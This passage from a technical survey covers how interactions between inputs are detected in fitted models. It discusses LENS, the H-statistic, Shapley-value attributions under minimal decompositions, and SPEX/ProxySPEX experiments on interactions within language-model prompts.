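For each pair, the method fixes the two inputs at every combination on a 12-by-12 grid and averages the predictions over real rows of data. It then removes the row and column averages, which leaves a table of the pair's interaction. Call the first model's table r and the second model's table s. The replication ratio is

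(average of r·s over the cells) / (average of r² over the cells).

The ratio is 1 if the second model fully reproduces the pattern, and close to 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. The third part of the data supplies the rows for the second model's averages and shows how precise those averages are.

Gao and Sun used the method on 678,013 French motor insurance policies with nine inputs. In the first split of the data, the strongest interaction was between vehicle age and brand, and the second model reproduced 78% of it. Much of this interaction came from new cars of one brand, which had 0.45 claims per policy-year, compared with 0.08 for older cars of the same brand.

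The fifth strongest interaction, between vehicle age and region, had a ratio of only 3%. Each model had learned large corrections for new cars in particular regions, based on only a few hundred to a few thousand new cars per region, and these corrections mostly differed between models. Someone who kept the five strongest pairs from a single model would have included this pair.

A high ratio isn't enough, because two models can share a weak false pattern. When Gao and Sun fitted neural networks to an additive function of 50 inputs and judged each pair only relative to its own strength and that of the other pairs, they wrongly kept 403 of the 1,225 pairs on average. So LENS also requires the reproduced part to reach 2% of the standard deviation of the model's predictions. The false pairs typically reached 0.16%, while true pairs in another simulation typically reached 24%.

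The next table compares methods for deciding which pairs to keep. The first simulation has three true interactions among 1,225 pairs, and the second uses ten benchmark functions. All the methods analyse tree-based models.

| Method | False share of list, first simulation | True pairs found | False share of list, benchmarks | True pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | 1% | 100% | 0% | 62% |
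| DIAMOND (comparison with artificial decoy inputs) | 18% | 93% | 7% | 31% |
| FAST (additive model with selected pairs) | 85% | 100% | 51% | 90% |
| Friedman's H-statistic with 100 refits | 96% | 100% | 72% | 96% |
| iLOCO-Split (refits without each input and pair) | 98% | 85%–100% | 67% | 60% |

(In the first simulation iLOCO-Split found every true pair. The 85% comes from a variant with correlated inputs.)

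The 62% for LENS looks low partly because the benchmarks count any two inputs in the same term of the formula as interacting, however weakly. In 40 of the 104 labelled pairs, the interaction is below 2% of the function's standard deviation, and two of those pairs have no interaction. LENS found 91% of the other 64 with boosted trees and all of them with a neural network. This comparison favours LENS because its own threshold is also 2%. With a cutoff of 1%, it found 76% to 81%, still about twice as many as DIAMOND.

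The replicated pairs can also improve predictions. When each insurance model was fitted to only 20,000 policies, the boosted trees predicted worse than an additive model. Adding the six or seven pairs that LENS kept made the additive model predict better than the trees, the original additive model, and an additive model with all 36 pairs. On two credit datasets, where the trees had no advantage over an additive model, LENS kept few pairs, and the pairs it kept changed almost completely from one split of the data to the next.

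Each model uses only a third of the data, so the method can miss weak interactions. It also misses interactions that average to zero over the other inputs. If x3 averages zero and is independent of the other inputs, the function x1·x2·x3 gives a table of zeros for x1 and x2, although a mixed difference at any non-zero x3 would reveal their interaction.

### Friedman's H-statistic

The H-statistic, which Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu introduced in the 2000s, is one of the best-known measures of interaction in fitted models. It starts from the same kind of table of average predictions. Let M be the variance that the two main effects account for, and Δ the variance of what remains after removing them. Then

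H² = Δ / (M + Δ).

H² is therefore the interaction's share of the variation in the table, and it takes no account of how much variation there is. Gao and Sun show what can go wrong with four independent inputs that are each −1 or 1. Suppose the true function is 10·x1 + x1·x2 and the fitted model is

10·x1 + x1·x2 + 0.001·x3·x4.

For x1 and x2, Δ is 1 and M is 100, so H² is about 0.01. For x3 and x4, M is zero, so H² is 1, its maximum, and would stay 1 if the false interaction were smaller.

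For boosted trees fitted to twelve test functions, the 15 pairs with the highest H² included 48% of the true pairs on average. Ranking by Δ alone raised this to 88%. Most of the false pairs near the top of the H² ranking joined two inputs that the true function didn't use.

A model's predictions where there are no data can also affect the H-statistic. Sorokina and colleagues computed it for a model fitted to x1³ + x2³, which has no interaction, and got 0.024. After they removed all data points where both inputs were positive, it rose to 0.082. The statistic averages predictions over combinations of inputs, including those the data no longer contained, where the model had to extrapolate.

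### Detection on true functions and fitted models

In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) separates the errors of detection methods from those of the fitted models by applying each method first to the true function and then to models fitted to 3,000 slightly noisy samples from it. The functions have eight inputs and include products, a three-way interaction and an interaction that a fifth input switches on.

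Oh's index for a pair is the mixed difference from the previous section, averaged over 200 rows of data. The new values come from the case being explained, and the old values come from each row. Oh compares this index with k-SII, which is based on Shapley values, and with the H-statistic. For a function with k interacting pairs, each index's score is the share of its k highest-ranked pairs that interact.

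| Model analysed | H-statistic, whole dataset | Oh's index, single predictions | k-SII, single predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random forest | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Boosted trees | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Neural network | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The first column isn't directly comparable with the other two. Ranking pairs for a single prediction is harder, because a true interaction can be close to zero for a particular case. When Oh averaged the two local indices over many cases, both ranked all the true pairs first for every model. The low H-statistic scores for boosted trees and neural networks are what we would expect if faint false interactions get high values of H².

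In the same benchmark, Oh's index was exactly zero for every pair when he analysed an additive function directly. On the fitted models, the largest false value for a single prediction averaged 7% of the output's standard deviation for random forests, 5% for boosted trees and 2% for neural networks. The fitted models may really contain these interactions, so the index isn't necessarily wrong.

*SAILS* describes a method that also tries to show what an interaction looks like. It divides the range of one input, say x1, into intervals. For each case in an interval, it measures how much the prediction changes as x1 moves across that interval. For x1³ + x2 + 0.5·x1·x2, the slope in x1 is 3·x1² + 0.5·x2. At a fixed x1, the slope can vary only because of x2, so x2 must interact with x1. The method fits an additive model to the slopes in each interval and tests which inputs help explain them.

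In simulations with nine inputs, five of which interacted with x1, the method was nearly always right when applied to the true function. It found no interaction between x1 and an irrelevant input, even though their correlation was 0.85. The results varied more on fitted models, and for a support vector machine the method often reported interactions between x1 and every other input.

The paper notes that such results are hard to check because nobody knows which interactions the fitted models contain. The results for this support vector machine are probably correct, though. Its output is a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves, and each curve is a product with one factor per input, so all the inputs generally interact. Mixed differences could confirm this.

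The paper treats the p-values in this method as a rough guide because they don't measure support from the data. The usual test assumes that the slopes contain random errors, but these slopes come from a model that always gives the same output for the same input. In boosted trees that predict a city's power consumption, all six other inputs appeared to interact with solar radiation, and the largest p-value was about 6·10⁻¹⁰.

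### When correlation hides an interaction

If x1 and x2 are almost equal, x1·x2 is almost the same as x1², so the data can make an interaction look like a main effect. The following identity shows how little is left:

x1·x2 = (x1² + x2²)/2 − (x1 − x2)²/2.

The first part is additive, and the second shrinks as the correlation grows. For standard normal inputs, the pure interaction's share of the variance falls from 5% at a correlation of 0.8 to 0.01% at 0.99. At that correlation, even a function of x1 alone accounts for 99% of the variance.

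A refitting test would have great difficulty detecting this interaction. Suppose the noise's standard deviation is a tenth of the product's. Even with perfectly fitted models, forbidding the interaction raises the prediction error only from 0.1000 to 0.1005 times the product's standard deviation.

If x1 and x2 are nearly equal throughout the data, one model might learn x1·x2 and another x1². Their minimal structures are {x1, x2} and {x1}. A single query at x1 = 3 and x2 = −3 distinguishes the models, since the first returns −9 and the second 9, but it doesn't show which model is right. For that we need data in which x1 and x2 differ more.

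A third input can hide an interaction too. Suppose the true function is x1·x2 and x3 is almost a copy of x2. If we forbid a model to combine x1 with x2, it can use x1·x3 instead and lose almost no accuracy. The same happens if we forbid it to combine x1 with x3, so neither test detects the interaction. Sorokina and colleagues deal with this by first removing inputs that the model doesn't need, but whether x2 or x3 remains depends on which they try to remove first. Forbidding both combinations at once would also reveal the interaction, but not which of the two inputs is responsible.

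Tests of single inputs have the same weakness. Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling*, measured how much a model's error rises when they refit it without one input. In a simulation with 500 correlated inputs and 200 observations, this measure barely distinguished half of the relevant inputs from the irrelevant ones. They suggest that correlation may be part of the reason, along with having less data after splitting the sample.

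Replication can produce the opposite error. Gao and Sun simulated an interaction between two inputs and added a noisy copy of each, with correlation 0.9. With boosted trees, LENS returned the true pair and two false pairs involving the copies in 19 of 20 runs. With a neural network, it returned only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs. The trees had learned part of the interaction through the copies, and did so again on new data. The extra pairs were therefore interactions of the model but not of the function that generated the data.

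## What minimality guarantees for feature attributions

People often explain a model's prediction with feature attributions, which divide the prediction among the inputs and give one number per input instead of a list of interaction terms. If a model values a house at 450,000 when the average is 400,000, the attributions might be +70,000 for its location and −20,000 for its size. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is one of the most popular attribution methods. It computes Shapley values, each of which is a weighted sum of terms from an additive decomposition. If the terms include spurious interactions, some of the credit can go to inputs that the model doesn't use.

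### From terms to Shapley values

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group of players earns together. A player's Shapley value is the amount by which the group's earnings rise when that player joins, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join one at a time.

To explain a prediction, we treat the inputs as players. The earnings of a group S are F_S − F_∅, where F_S is the output after we remove every input outside S, and F_∅ is the output after we remove all inputs. In *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, Gevaert and Saeys calculate these earnings for f = x1 + x2 + x2·x3 at the point (3, 4, 5), with a baseline of zero for every input.

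| Inputs present | none | x1 | x2 | x3 | x1, x2 | x1, x3 | x2, x3 | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 24 | 27 |

x1 adds 3 whenever it joins. x2 adds 4 if it joins before x3 and 24 if it joins after, so its average is 14. x3 adds nothing before x2 and 20 after it, which averages 10. The three values add up to 27, the whole output.

We can get the same numbers from the anchored decomposition, whose non-zero terms at this point are 3 for x1, 4 for x2 and 20 for the pair {x2, x3}. An input's Shapley value is the sum of all the terms that contain it, each divided by the number of inputs in the term:

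φ_i = Σ f_S(x) / |S|, summed over all groups S that contain i.

This gives 3 for x1, 4 + 20/2 = 14 for x2 and 20/2 = 10 for x3. The formula works because a term on S is added to the earnings only when the last member of S joins. Each member is equally likely to be last, so on average each gets an equal share of the term.

Gevaert and Saeys (2022), in *PDD-SHAP*, adapt their proof of this formula from Art Owen's 2014 proof for shares of variance. Fumagalli and colleagues point out that the formula is a standard result in game theory, where the terms are called Harsanyi dividends.

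The formula holds for any decomposition if we compute the earnings with the matching removal rule, so a decomposition that isn't minimal can change the attributions a lot. Suppose a rule splits the same function into 2·x1, x2 and a three-way term x2·x3 − x1. At (3, 4, 5), these terms are 6, 4 and 17, so x1 gets 6 + 17/3, or about 11.7. The score for x1 also rises with x2 and x3, although x1 doesn't interact with either.

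### Two guarantees and their conditions

Gevaert and Saeys prove two properties of attributions based on minimal decompositions, which they call functional null and functional dummy.

Functional null means that an input the model ignores gets a score of zero at every point, and so does every group that contains it. This holds if the decomposition is minimal and each score is a weighted sum of the changes in a group's value when inputs join it. No non-zero term of a minimal decomposition contains an input the model ignores, so a group's value never changes when that input joins.

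The functional dummy property concerns additive inputs, which interact with no other input. The score of an additive input depends only on its own value, and every interaction score for a larger group containing it is zero. Gevaert and Saeys prove this for methods that explain the model's output itself and whose weights are probabilities. In a minimal decomposition, the only non-zero term containing an additive input is its main effect. The input therefore adds the same amount to any group of inputs it joins, and since the weights add up to 1, its score equals its main effect.

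The second guarantee can fail for methods that explain something other than the output, such as its variance. Let f = x1 + x2, where both inputs have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. With the marginal rule, x1 and x2 each account for a variance of 1 on their own, but together they account for 3.6. A variance-based method therefore reports an interaction of 1.6 for an additive function, even though the decomposition is minimal. Fumagalli and colleagues describe similar distortions, which come from the covariances between terms. Functional null still holds here, because removing an input that the function doesn't depend on leaves the function, and hence its variance, unchanged.

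Both guarantees cover many methods besides the Shapley value. The next table compares four of them on the example above. Occlusion removes one input and records the drop in the output. The Banzhaf value averages an input's contribution over all groups of other inputs it could join, weighting each group equally.

| Method | Share of a k-input term that each member gets | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
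| Add the input to an empty group | all if k = 1, otherwise none | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/2^(k−1) | 3 | 14 | 10 |
| Shapley value | 1/k | 3 | 14 | 10 |
| Occlusion | all | 3 | 24 | 20 |

Fumagalli and colleagues call the scores in the first row pure effects and those in the last row full effects, with methods such as the Shapley value in between. All four methods agree on x1 because it is additive. They can disagree only about inputs that interact. Occlusion counts the interaction of 20 twice.

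### What the guarantees leave open

An input can get a score of zero even if the model uses it. If we change the baseline of x3 from 0 to 5 in the same example, x3 equals its baseline, so removing it changes nothing. The scores become 3, 24 and 0.

Occlusion can also miss an input when another input masks its effect. For max(x1, x2) at (1, 2) with a baseline of zero, removing x1 leaves the output at 2, so occlusion gives x1 a score of zero. The Shapley value gives x1 a score of 0.5, because adding x1 first raises the output by 1, adding it second raises it by 0, and the Shapley value averages the two.

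Under the anchored and ANOVA rules, if an input's Shapley value is zero at every point, the model ignores that input. The Shapley value is itself a function with terms f_S/|S|, and when it is zero everywhere, all of its terms must be zero.

Minimality also doesn't guarantee that inputs with the same role and the same value get the same score. Suppose a model adds up the marks from two exams, and students average 40 on the first and 60 on the second. Under the marginal rule, a student with 50 on both gets +10 for the first exam and −10 for the second. Gevaert and Saeys treat equal scores as a separate property, which requires the rule to remove both inputs in the same way. I don't think the unequal scores are a flaw here, since 50 is above average on the first exam and below average on the second.

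### Recovering an additive model from its scores

If a model has no interactions and the removal rule is minimal, plotting each input's scores against its values recovers its main effect. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove this for interventional SHAP, however strongly the inputs depend on one another. Their term "interventional" refers to the marginal rule, not the causal-graph rule, which fails the minimality test.

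Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, draw the same distinction for plots of average predictions. Partial dependence plots, which use the marginal rule, recover the parts of an additive function. Plots based on conditional averages do so only if the inputs are independent. (Confusingly, statisticians call the second kind marginal plots.)

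In practice, the points in a plot of Shapley values are often scattered around a curve instead of lying on it. With a minimal rule, such scatter proves that the input interacts with others, because an additive input's score depends only on its own value. With the conditional rule, correlation is enough to cause scatter. For f = x1 + x2 and a correlation of 0.8 between standard normal inputs, the conditional score of x1 is

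x1 + 0.4·(x1 − x2).

Of two people with x1 = 2, the one with x2 = 2 then gets a score of 2 for x1, and the one with x2 = 0 gets 2.8.

If a model has interactions, we also need scores for groups of inputs. The Shapley interaction index gives the pair {x2, x3} a score of 20 in our example. But the three Shapley values already add up to 27, so including the pair would count the interaction twice. Bordt and von Luxburg avoid this with n-Shapley values, which score all groups of up to n inputs and always add up to the output. For n = 2, they subtract half of each pair's interaction score from the Shapley value of each input in the pair. The score of x2 falls from 14 to 4 and that of x3 from 10 to 0, which leaves the original terms 3, 4 and 20.

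The n-Shapley values provably recover the terms of any model in which no more than n inputs interact jointly. So do two other families of scores, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap. When more than n inputs interact jointly, these methods can disagree. For x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero and n = 2, Shapley–Taylor gives each pair 1/3 and each single input 0, while the n-Shapley values are 1/2 for each pair and −1/6 for each single input. Both sets of scores add up to 1, but neither can represent a three-way interaction.

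Real models can require a large n. In Bordt and von Luxburg's experiments on predicting income from census data, a random forest relied on very high-order interactions. For a nearest-neighbour classifier with ten inputs, the scores for age were widely scattered at n = 1 and formed a clear curve only at n = 10.

### How an ignored input gets credit

The conditional rule breaks the first guarantee. For f = x1 and standard normal inputs with correlation ρ, it adds the needless terms ρ·x2 for x2 and −ρ·x2 for the pair. After we share out the pair term, the scores are

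x1: x1 − ρ·x2/2,

x2: ρ·x2/2.

If ρ is 0.8, then at x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 the model's output is exactly average, but x2 gets +0.4 and x1 gets −0.4. (Gevaert and Saeys print −ρ/2 as the score of x2 at this point because they apply the formula for x1.)

This seems to contradict one of the main arguments for Shapley values. The Shapley value is the only way to divide earnings that has four properties:

- The players' shares add up to the total.
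- Renaming the players doesn't change anyone's share.
- If we add two games together, each player's shares add up too, and scaling a game scales the shares.
- A player who always adds the same amount gets that amount.

By the last property, a player who never adds anything gets nothing. But these properties concern the players in the game, and the removal rule makes x2 add something there even though the model ignores it. If x2 joins first, the conditional average rises from 0 to 0.8.

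The uniqueness theorem doesn't help us choose a removal rule either, because each rule turns the same model into a different game with its own unique Shapley value. Gevaert and Saeys therefore state their guarantees in terms of the function instead of the game.

The second guarantee fails in the same way, because the spurious pair term in the decomposition of x1 + x2 gives an interaction score to two inputs that do not interact.

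### When credit for indirect influence is useful

People may want such credit if the lending model that ignores ethnicity uses applicants' postcodes, which can act as a proxy for ethnicity. A score of zero for ethnicity might then wrongly reassure people that the model treats all groups alike.

An applicant may ask whether changing only the ethnicity on the form would change the decision. It would not, and a minimal decomposition correctly gives ethnicity zero. The model's scores may still differ between ethnic groups, and a regulator who wants to check this needs conditional averages. Gevaert and Saeys therefore present functional null as a description of how a method behaves, and don't require every good method to have it.

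Even for the regulator's question, I think the conditional averages are more useful than the conditional Shapley values. For f = x1 with ρ = 0.8, the average output among cases with x2 = 1 is 0.8, but the Shapley value of x2 is only 0.4 because x2 shares the credit with x1. Adding more proxies reduces each input's share further. If the model uses one of two inputs that are always equal, each gets half the credit, and with ten such inputs each gets a tenth, although neither the model nor the differences between groups have changed. A regulator can avoid this by comparing the groups' average scores.

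The case for conditional Shapley values is stronger when someone wants to learn about the data. Suppose x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.99, and one model returns x1 while another returns x2. Their predictions are almost the same, but marginal Shapley values give all the credit to x1 in the first model and to x2 in the second. Conditional Shapley values split the credit about equally in both models when the two inputs have similar values. This helps a scientist who wants to know which measurements carry information and doesn't care which of the two models training happened to produce.

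The generalised functional ANOVA is another option. Whenever it is unique, we can divide each term equally among the inputs in that term and give zero attribution to inputs the function ignores, while still using the real joint distribution of the inputs.

A decomposition can also help change a model. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, show that deleting every term that contains a protected input can reduce both direct and indirect bias. Suppose a model predicts pay as 2·x1 + x2, where x1 is age and x2 is experience, both standard normal with correlation 0.8. Deleting the age term leaves x2. Removing age from the data and retraining the model would instead give about 2.6·x2, because the coefficient on experience would then include much of the effect of age.

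Deleting the terms that involve a protected input can't remove bias from a model that already ignores that input. A minimal decomposition of the lender's model has no terms involving ethnicity, so there is nothing to delete, and the effect of postcode remains.

### Computing Shapley values from fewer terms

Computing Shapley values directly from their definition requires the value assigned to each of the 2^d groups of inputs. If we know the minimal dependency structure, we can skip most of these groups, because every term outside that structure is zero in a minimal decomposition. Hooker's ten-input test function has 26 interacting groups, including single inputs, so with the anchored rule we can compute all ten Shapley values from 27 queries instead of 1,024.

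In *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, Andrew Herren and Richard Hahn use tests for interactions to choose which groups of inputs to evaluate. In their formula for three inputs, the Shapley value of x1 is a weighted average of four differences, one for each combination of x2 and x3 being present or absent, with weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. If x1 is additive, all four differences are equal, so we need only one, which takes two queries instead of eight.

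We can also compute Shapley values from a decomposition that isn't minimal. *Computing SHAP Efficiently Using Model Structure Information* (2023) describes how to compute the Shapley values of each term separately and add them up, which works because Shapley values are linear. This is fast if the model is a sum of terms with few inputs each. The shortcut requires a removal rule that gives no credit to inputs outside a term, so it works with the marginal rule but not, in general, with the conditional rule.

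PDD-SHAP estimates the marginal decomposition of a model whose structure we don't know, using a background sample of data rows. It trains a small model for each term, up to a chosen group size, and then computes Shapley values from these small models without querying the original model again.

Gevaert and Saeys tested this on gradient-boosted trees for five datasets. They used 100 background rows and a regression tree for each term. The next table gives the time in seconds, including training, to explain up to 1,000 predictions.

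| Dataset | KernelSHAP | Fastest existing method tested | PDD-SHAP, up to pairs | PDD-SHAP, up to groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 1,061 | 67 | 6 | 85 |
| German credit | 1,125 | 73 | 12 | 371 |
| Superconductivity | 2,141 | 97 | 120 | not run |
| California housing | 239 | 68 | 2 | 8 |
| Abalone | 169 | 109 | 5 | 19 |

PDD-SHAP spends almost all of its time on training. With terms for up to two inputs, computing the explanations takes less than 0.2 seconds on every dataset. The superconductivity data have more than 3,000 pairs of inputs, so PDD-SHAP was slower there than the best alternative, but it would be faster for explaining more than about 1,200 predictions.

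With pairs included, the scores had an R² close to 0.9 or higher against sampled estimates of the Shapley values on most of the datasets. The rankings of the inputs usually agreed even better. Gevaert and Saeys conclude that most of the models have almost no interactions among more than two inputs, with the abalone model as an exception. I think this goes too far, because Shapley values divide each term equally among its inputs. If the inputs are independent, a three-way term adds only a ninth as much variance to an input's score as a main effect of the same variance, so a model could have sizeable three-way interactions that hardly affect this comparison.

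Approximation can also weaken the guarantee for ignored inputs. PDD-SHAP fits each pair term to what remains after subtracting the estimated lower-order terms. Suppose the model uses x1 and ignores x2. If the tree for x1 is too shallow to capture its main effect, the tree for the pair can reduce the remaining error by splitting on x2, which then receives some of the attribution. Fully grown trees avoid this problem because the tree for x1 matches its targets exactly and leaves nothing for the pair to fit.

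For tree-based models, *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) presents an algorithm that estimates the averages for all groups of inputs, then derives both the Shapley values and the full decomposition with little extra computation. The paper recommends estimating the full decomposition because Shapley values alone don't determine the model. For example, at (3, 4, 5) with a baseline of zero, x1 + x2 + x2·x3 and x1 + 3.5·x2 + 2·x3 both have Shapley values 3, 14 and 10, but only the first function has an interaction.

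More complete explanations can be harder to use, though. Among the kinds of explanation Tan and colleagues compared, those that included interactions tended to reproduce the model's predictions most accurately. But in their user study, machine-learning practitioners made better use of explanations that showed each input separately.

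## Experiments on interactions in language models

A language model takes a sequence of words rather than d numbers, so to treat it as a function of numerical inputs, researchers study one prompt at a time. They divide the prompt into n pieces, such as words or sentences, and give the model altered copies in which a placeholder, or mask, replaces some of the pieces. For each copy they record one number from the model's output. This gives a function of n on-off inputs, where m_i is 1 if piece i stays and 0 if the mask replaces it.

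The number that the function returns depends on the task. For a model that classifies reviews, it can be the score for "positive" before the model converts scores into probabilities. For a model that writes text, it can be the log-odds of the next word, or the average log-probability of the model's answer to the full prompt. As with any classifier, a different scale can give a different minimal structure. But once we choose the prompt, the mask and the score, we can query all 2^n combinations, so the domain is a product and the function has exactly one minimal structure.

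### Möbius and Fourier terms

With on-off inputs, each term of an anchored or ANOVA decomposition is determined by a single coefficient. Let f(T) be the score when we keep only the pieces of the prompt in T. If the baseline is the fully masked prompt, we get the coefficient I(S) of the anchored term on S by applying the inclusion-exclusion formula to these scores. The term adds I(S) to the score when every piece in S is present, and nothing otherwise. These coefficients form the Möbius transform of f and are called Harsanyi dividends in game theory.

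The ANOVA decomposition with equal weights is the Fourier transform:

F(S) = (1/2^n) · Σ (−1)^(|S ∩ T|) · f(T), summed over all groups T.

Its term on S is F(S) when an even number of the pieces in S are present and −F(S) when an odd number are.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as an example. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model gives it a score of 3, and that the score falls to −1 if we mask "fails", to −2 if we mask "never", and to 1 if we mask both.

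| Group | Möbius coefficient | Fourier coefficient | Fourier term for the full sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| never | −2 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| fails | −3 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| never, fails | 7 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

The Möbius terms and the last column both add up to 3. The word "never" lowers the score in one decomposition and raises it in the other, because the Möbius term measures its effect when "fails" is absent, while the Fourier term averages over both cases. The two decompositions agree that the words interact. Both are minimal, so their largest groups are always the same. We can convert one into the other with

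I(S) = (−2)^|S| · Σ F(T), summed over all groups T that contain S.

For "never", this is −2·(−0.75 + 1.75) = −2.

### Small structures with long lists of terms

A function can have a simple minimal structure and still need a huge number of terms. Let f be 1 if at least one of n words is present and 0 otherwise. For three words,

f = m1 + m2 + m3 − m1·m2 − m1·m3 − m2·m3 + m1·m2·m3.

The minimal structure is the single group {m1, m2, m3}, but f has seven Möbius terms. With n variables, f is 1 minus the product of the factors (1 − mi), which expands to 2^n − 1 terms, each with coefficient 1 or −1.

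The next table compares some functions of ten words.

| Function | Groups in the minimal structure | Möbius terms | Fourier terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if all ten words are present | 1 | 1 | 1,024 |
| 1 if at least one word is present | 1 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| 1 if an odd number of words are present | 1 | 1,023 | 2 |
| Number of pairs of words present | 45 | 45 | 56 |

The first three functions have the same minimal structure, so we can't determine from it how many terms we need. The number of terms can differ even between two minimal decompositions.

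For a real language model, the exact minimal structure of a prompt is probably a single group containing every piece, as it is for the inputs of a fully connected network. The experiments below therefore look for a short list of terms that predicts the scores well, though one may not exist. In the "at least one" function, the 1,023 nonconstant Fourier terms are all the same size, so we need 921 of them to account for 90% of the variance.

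### SPEX

For prompts with hundreds of words, we can't query every masking or even list every group of three or four words. SPEX assumes that a few Fourier coefficients are large and that they belong to small groups. It searches for them with methods from error-correcting codes.

The method starts with a family of 256 maskings, chosen so that a Fourier transform of their scores gives 256 sums of coefficients. If few coefficients are large, most of these sums contain at most one large coefficient. To find out which group of words a large coefficient belongs to, the method repeats the 256 queries with certain words switched between kept and masked. A coefficient changes sign if the switch affects an odd number of words in its group, so the pattern of signs over many switches identifies the group. The switches come from an error-correcting code, so the group can still be identified if a few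 signs are wrong. Tyagi and Vybiral's search for interacting pairs uses a similar technique.

For a 100-word prompt, SPEX uses three such families and 41 versions of each, which takes 3·256·41 = 31,488 model calls. Kang and colleagues' settings are meant for groups of up to about five pieces.

The experiments covered three tasks: classifying film reviews, answering questions about a paragraph (DROP), and answering questions that require facts from several articles (HotpotQA). The first task used DistilBERT, a small classifier, and the other two used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A marker for unknown words served as the mask. The R² values below measure how well each method predicted the scores of 10,000 new random maskings per prompt. The additive column gives the better result from two methods that assign one number to each piece.

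| Task | Pieces | Calls per prompt, at most | Terms found | R², additive | R², SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 8–15 words | 21,504 | 370 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Reviews | 64–127 words | 31,488 | 118 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 43,008 | 82 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 27,648 | 77 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 43,008 | 36 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 21,504 | 108 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
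| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 31,488 | 73 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

(With up to 14 pieces there are fewer possible maskings than calls, so we could simply query them all.)

Since the score has no random noise, whatever the best additive function misses must come from interactions. In the short HotpotQA prompts, the additive column shows an R² of 0.38, so interactions account for about 62% of the variance. Allowing pairs raised R² to 0.63, groups of three raised it to 0.77, and groups of four raised it to 0.84. In the hospital data, by contrast, additive models with pairs predicted almost as well as those with larger groups. The gains from larger groups in HotpotQA make sense for questions whose answer combines facts from several sentences.

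For long prompts, SPEX misses most of the interactions. In the longest reviews, interactions account for about 41% of the variance, and SPEX recovers only 12 of those 41 percentage points. Its 82 terms approximate the score better than an additive function does, but we can't use them to determine which other interactions the score depends on.

The R² values also measure fit on text with about half of its pieces removed at random. For a prompt of 1,000 words, nearly all the test copies keep between 450 and 550. A list of terms could predict these scores well and still mispredict the score of the original prompt with one or two words missing. In a second test, Kang and colleagues start from the original prompt, remove the pieces that a method ranks as most influential, and measure how much the score changes. SPEX also did better than the additive methods on long prompts in this test.

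In HotpotQA, people have marked the sentences needed to answer each question, and SPEX's strongest interactions matched these better than those of other methods. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotations only list sentences, whereas SPEX reports how pieces of the input combine. Agreement with the annotations therefore doesn't show whether the model needs all of the marked sentences or just any one of them.

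In one case study, different words were responsible for two models' wrong answers to the same question. The prompt changes the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, and asks whether it is true that you should not pull the lever. GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among both uses of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the original problem. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was wrong about as often, but deleting a sentence about not having stretched raised its accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%, even though that sentence supports the correct answer.

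### Using trees to save model calls

Tens of thousands of calls per prompt take a lot of compute when the model is large. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes equally accurate predictions with about a tenth as many calls. It queries the model on random maskings, fits boosted trees to the scores, and computes the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly. About 200 of these coefficients predict almost as well as the full set.

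The number of calls is α·n·log2(n), with α between 2 and 8. For 100 pieces, that is between 1,329 and 5,315. The tests used reviews and DROP paragraphs of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA prompts of 64 to 128 sentences, and images with captions. Predictions on new maskings were about 15% to 25% better than those of an additive model. (For the two question-answering tasks, the paper's main text names Llama models with 8 billion parameters and its appendix names one with 3 billion.)

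Trees work well here because strong interactions tend to come with strong terms for smaller groups. On 20 reviews and 20 captioned images, Butler and colleagues removed one piece at a time from the groups with the largest coefficients, and more than 80% of the resulting smaller groups also had coefficients among the largest. The rule that a three-way interaction requires all three pairwise interactions doesn't guarantee this, since the "odd number of words" function follows the rule but its only Fourier term besides the constant is the one for all the words. The trees did poorly on functions that Butler and colleagues simulated with ten random groups of five inputs and no terms for smaller groups.

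The method also works for parts of a model, such as attention heads, which pass information between words. Butler and colleagues switched heads on and off in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three layers (96 heads) at a time, and measured accuracy on history questions. The language model was more accurate when they used interactions to choose which heads to remove than when they used an additive model. Interactions accounted for more of the variation in accuracy in the later layers.

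*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) points out that ProxySPEX returns the interactions of the trees, which may differ from those of the model, as in the three-leaf example. The paper's method, ProxySHAP, also fits trees, but can then estimate the interactions in the trees' errors and add them to the result. Across 54 datasets, some of them with language models, ProxySHAP was more accurate than ProxySPEX, often by a large factor.

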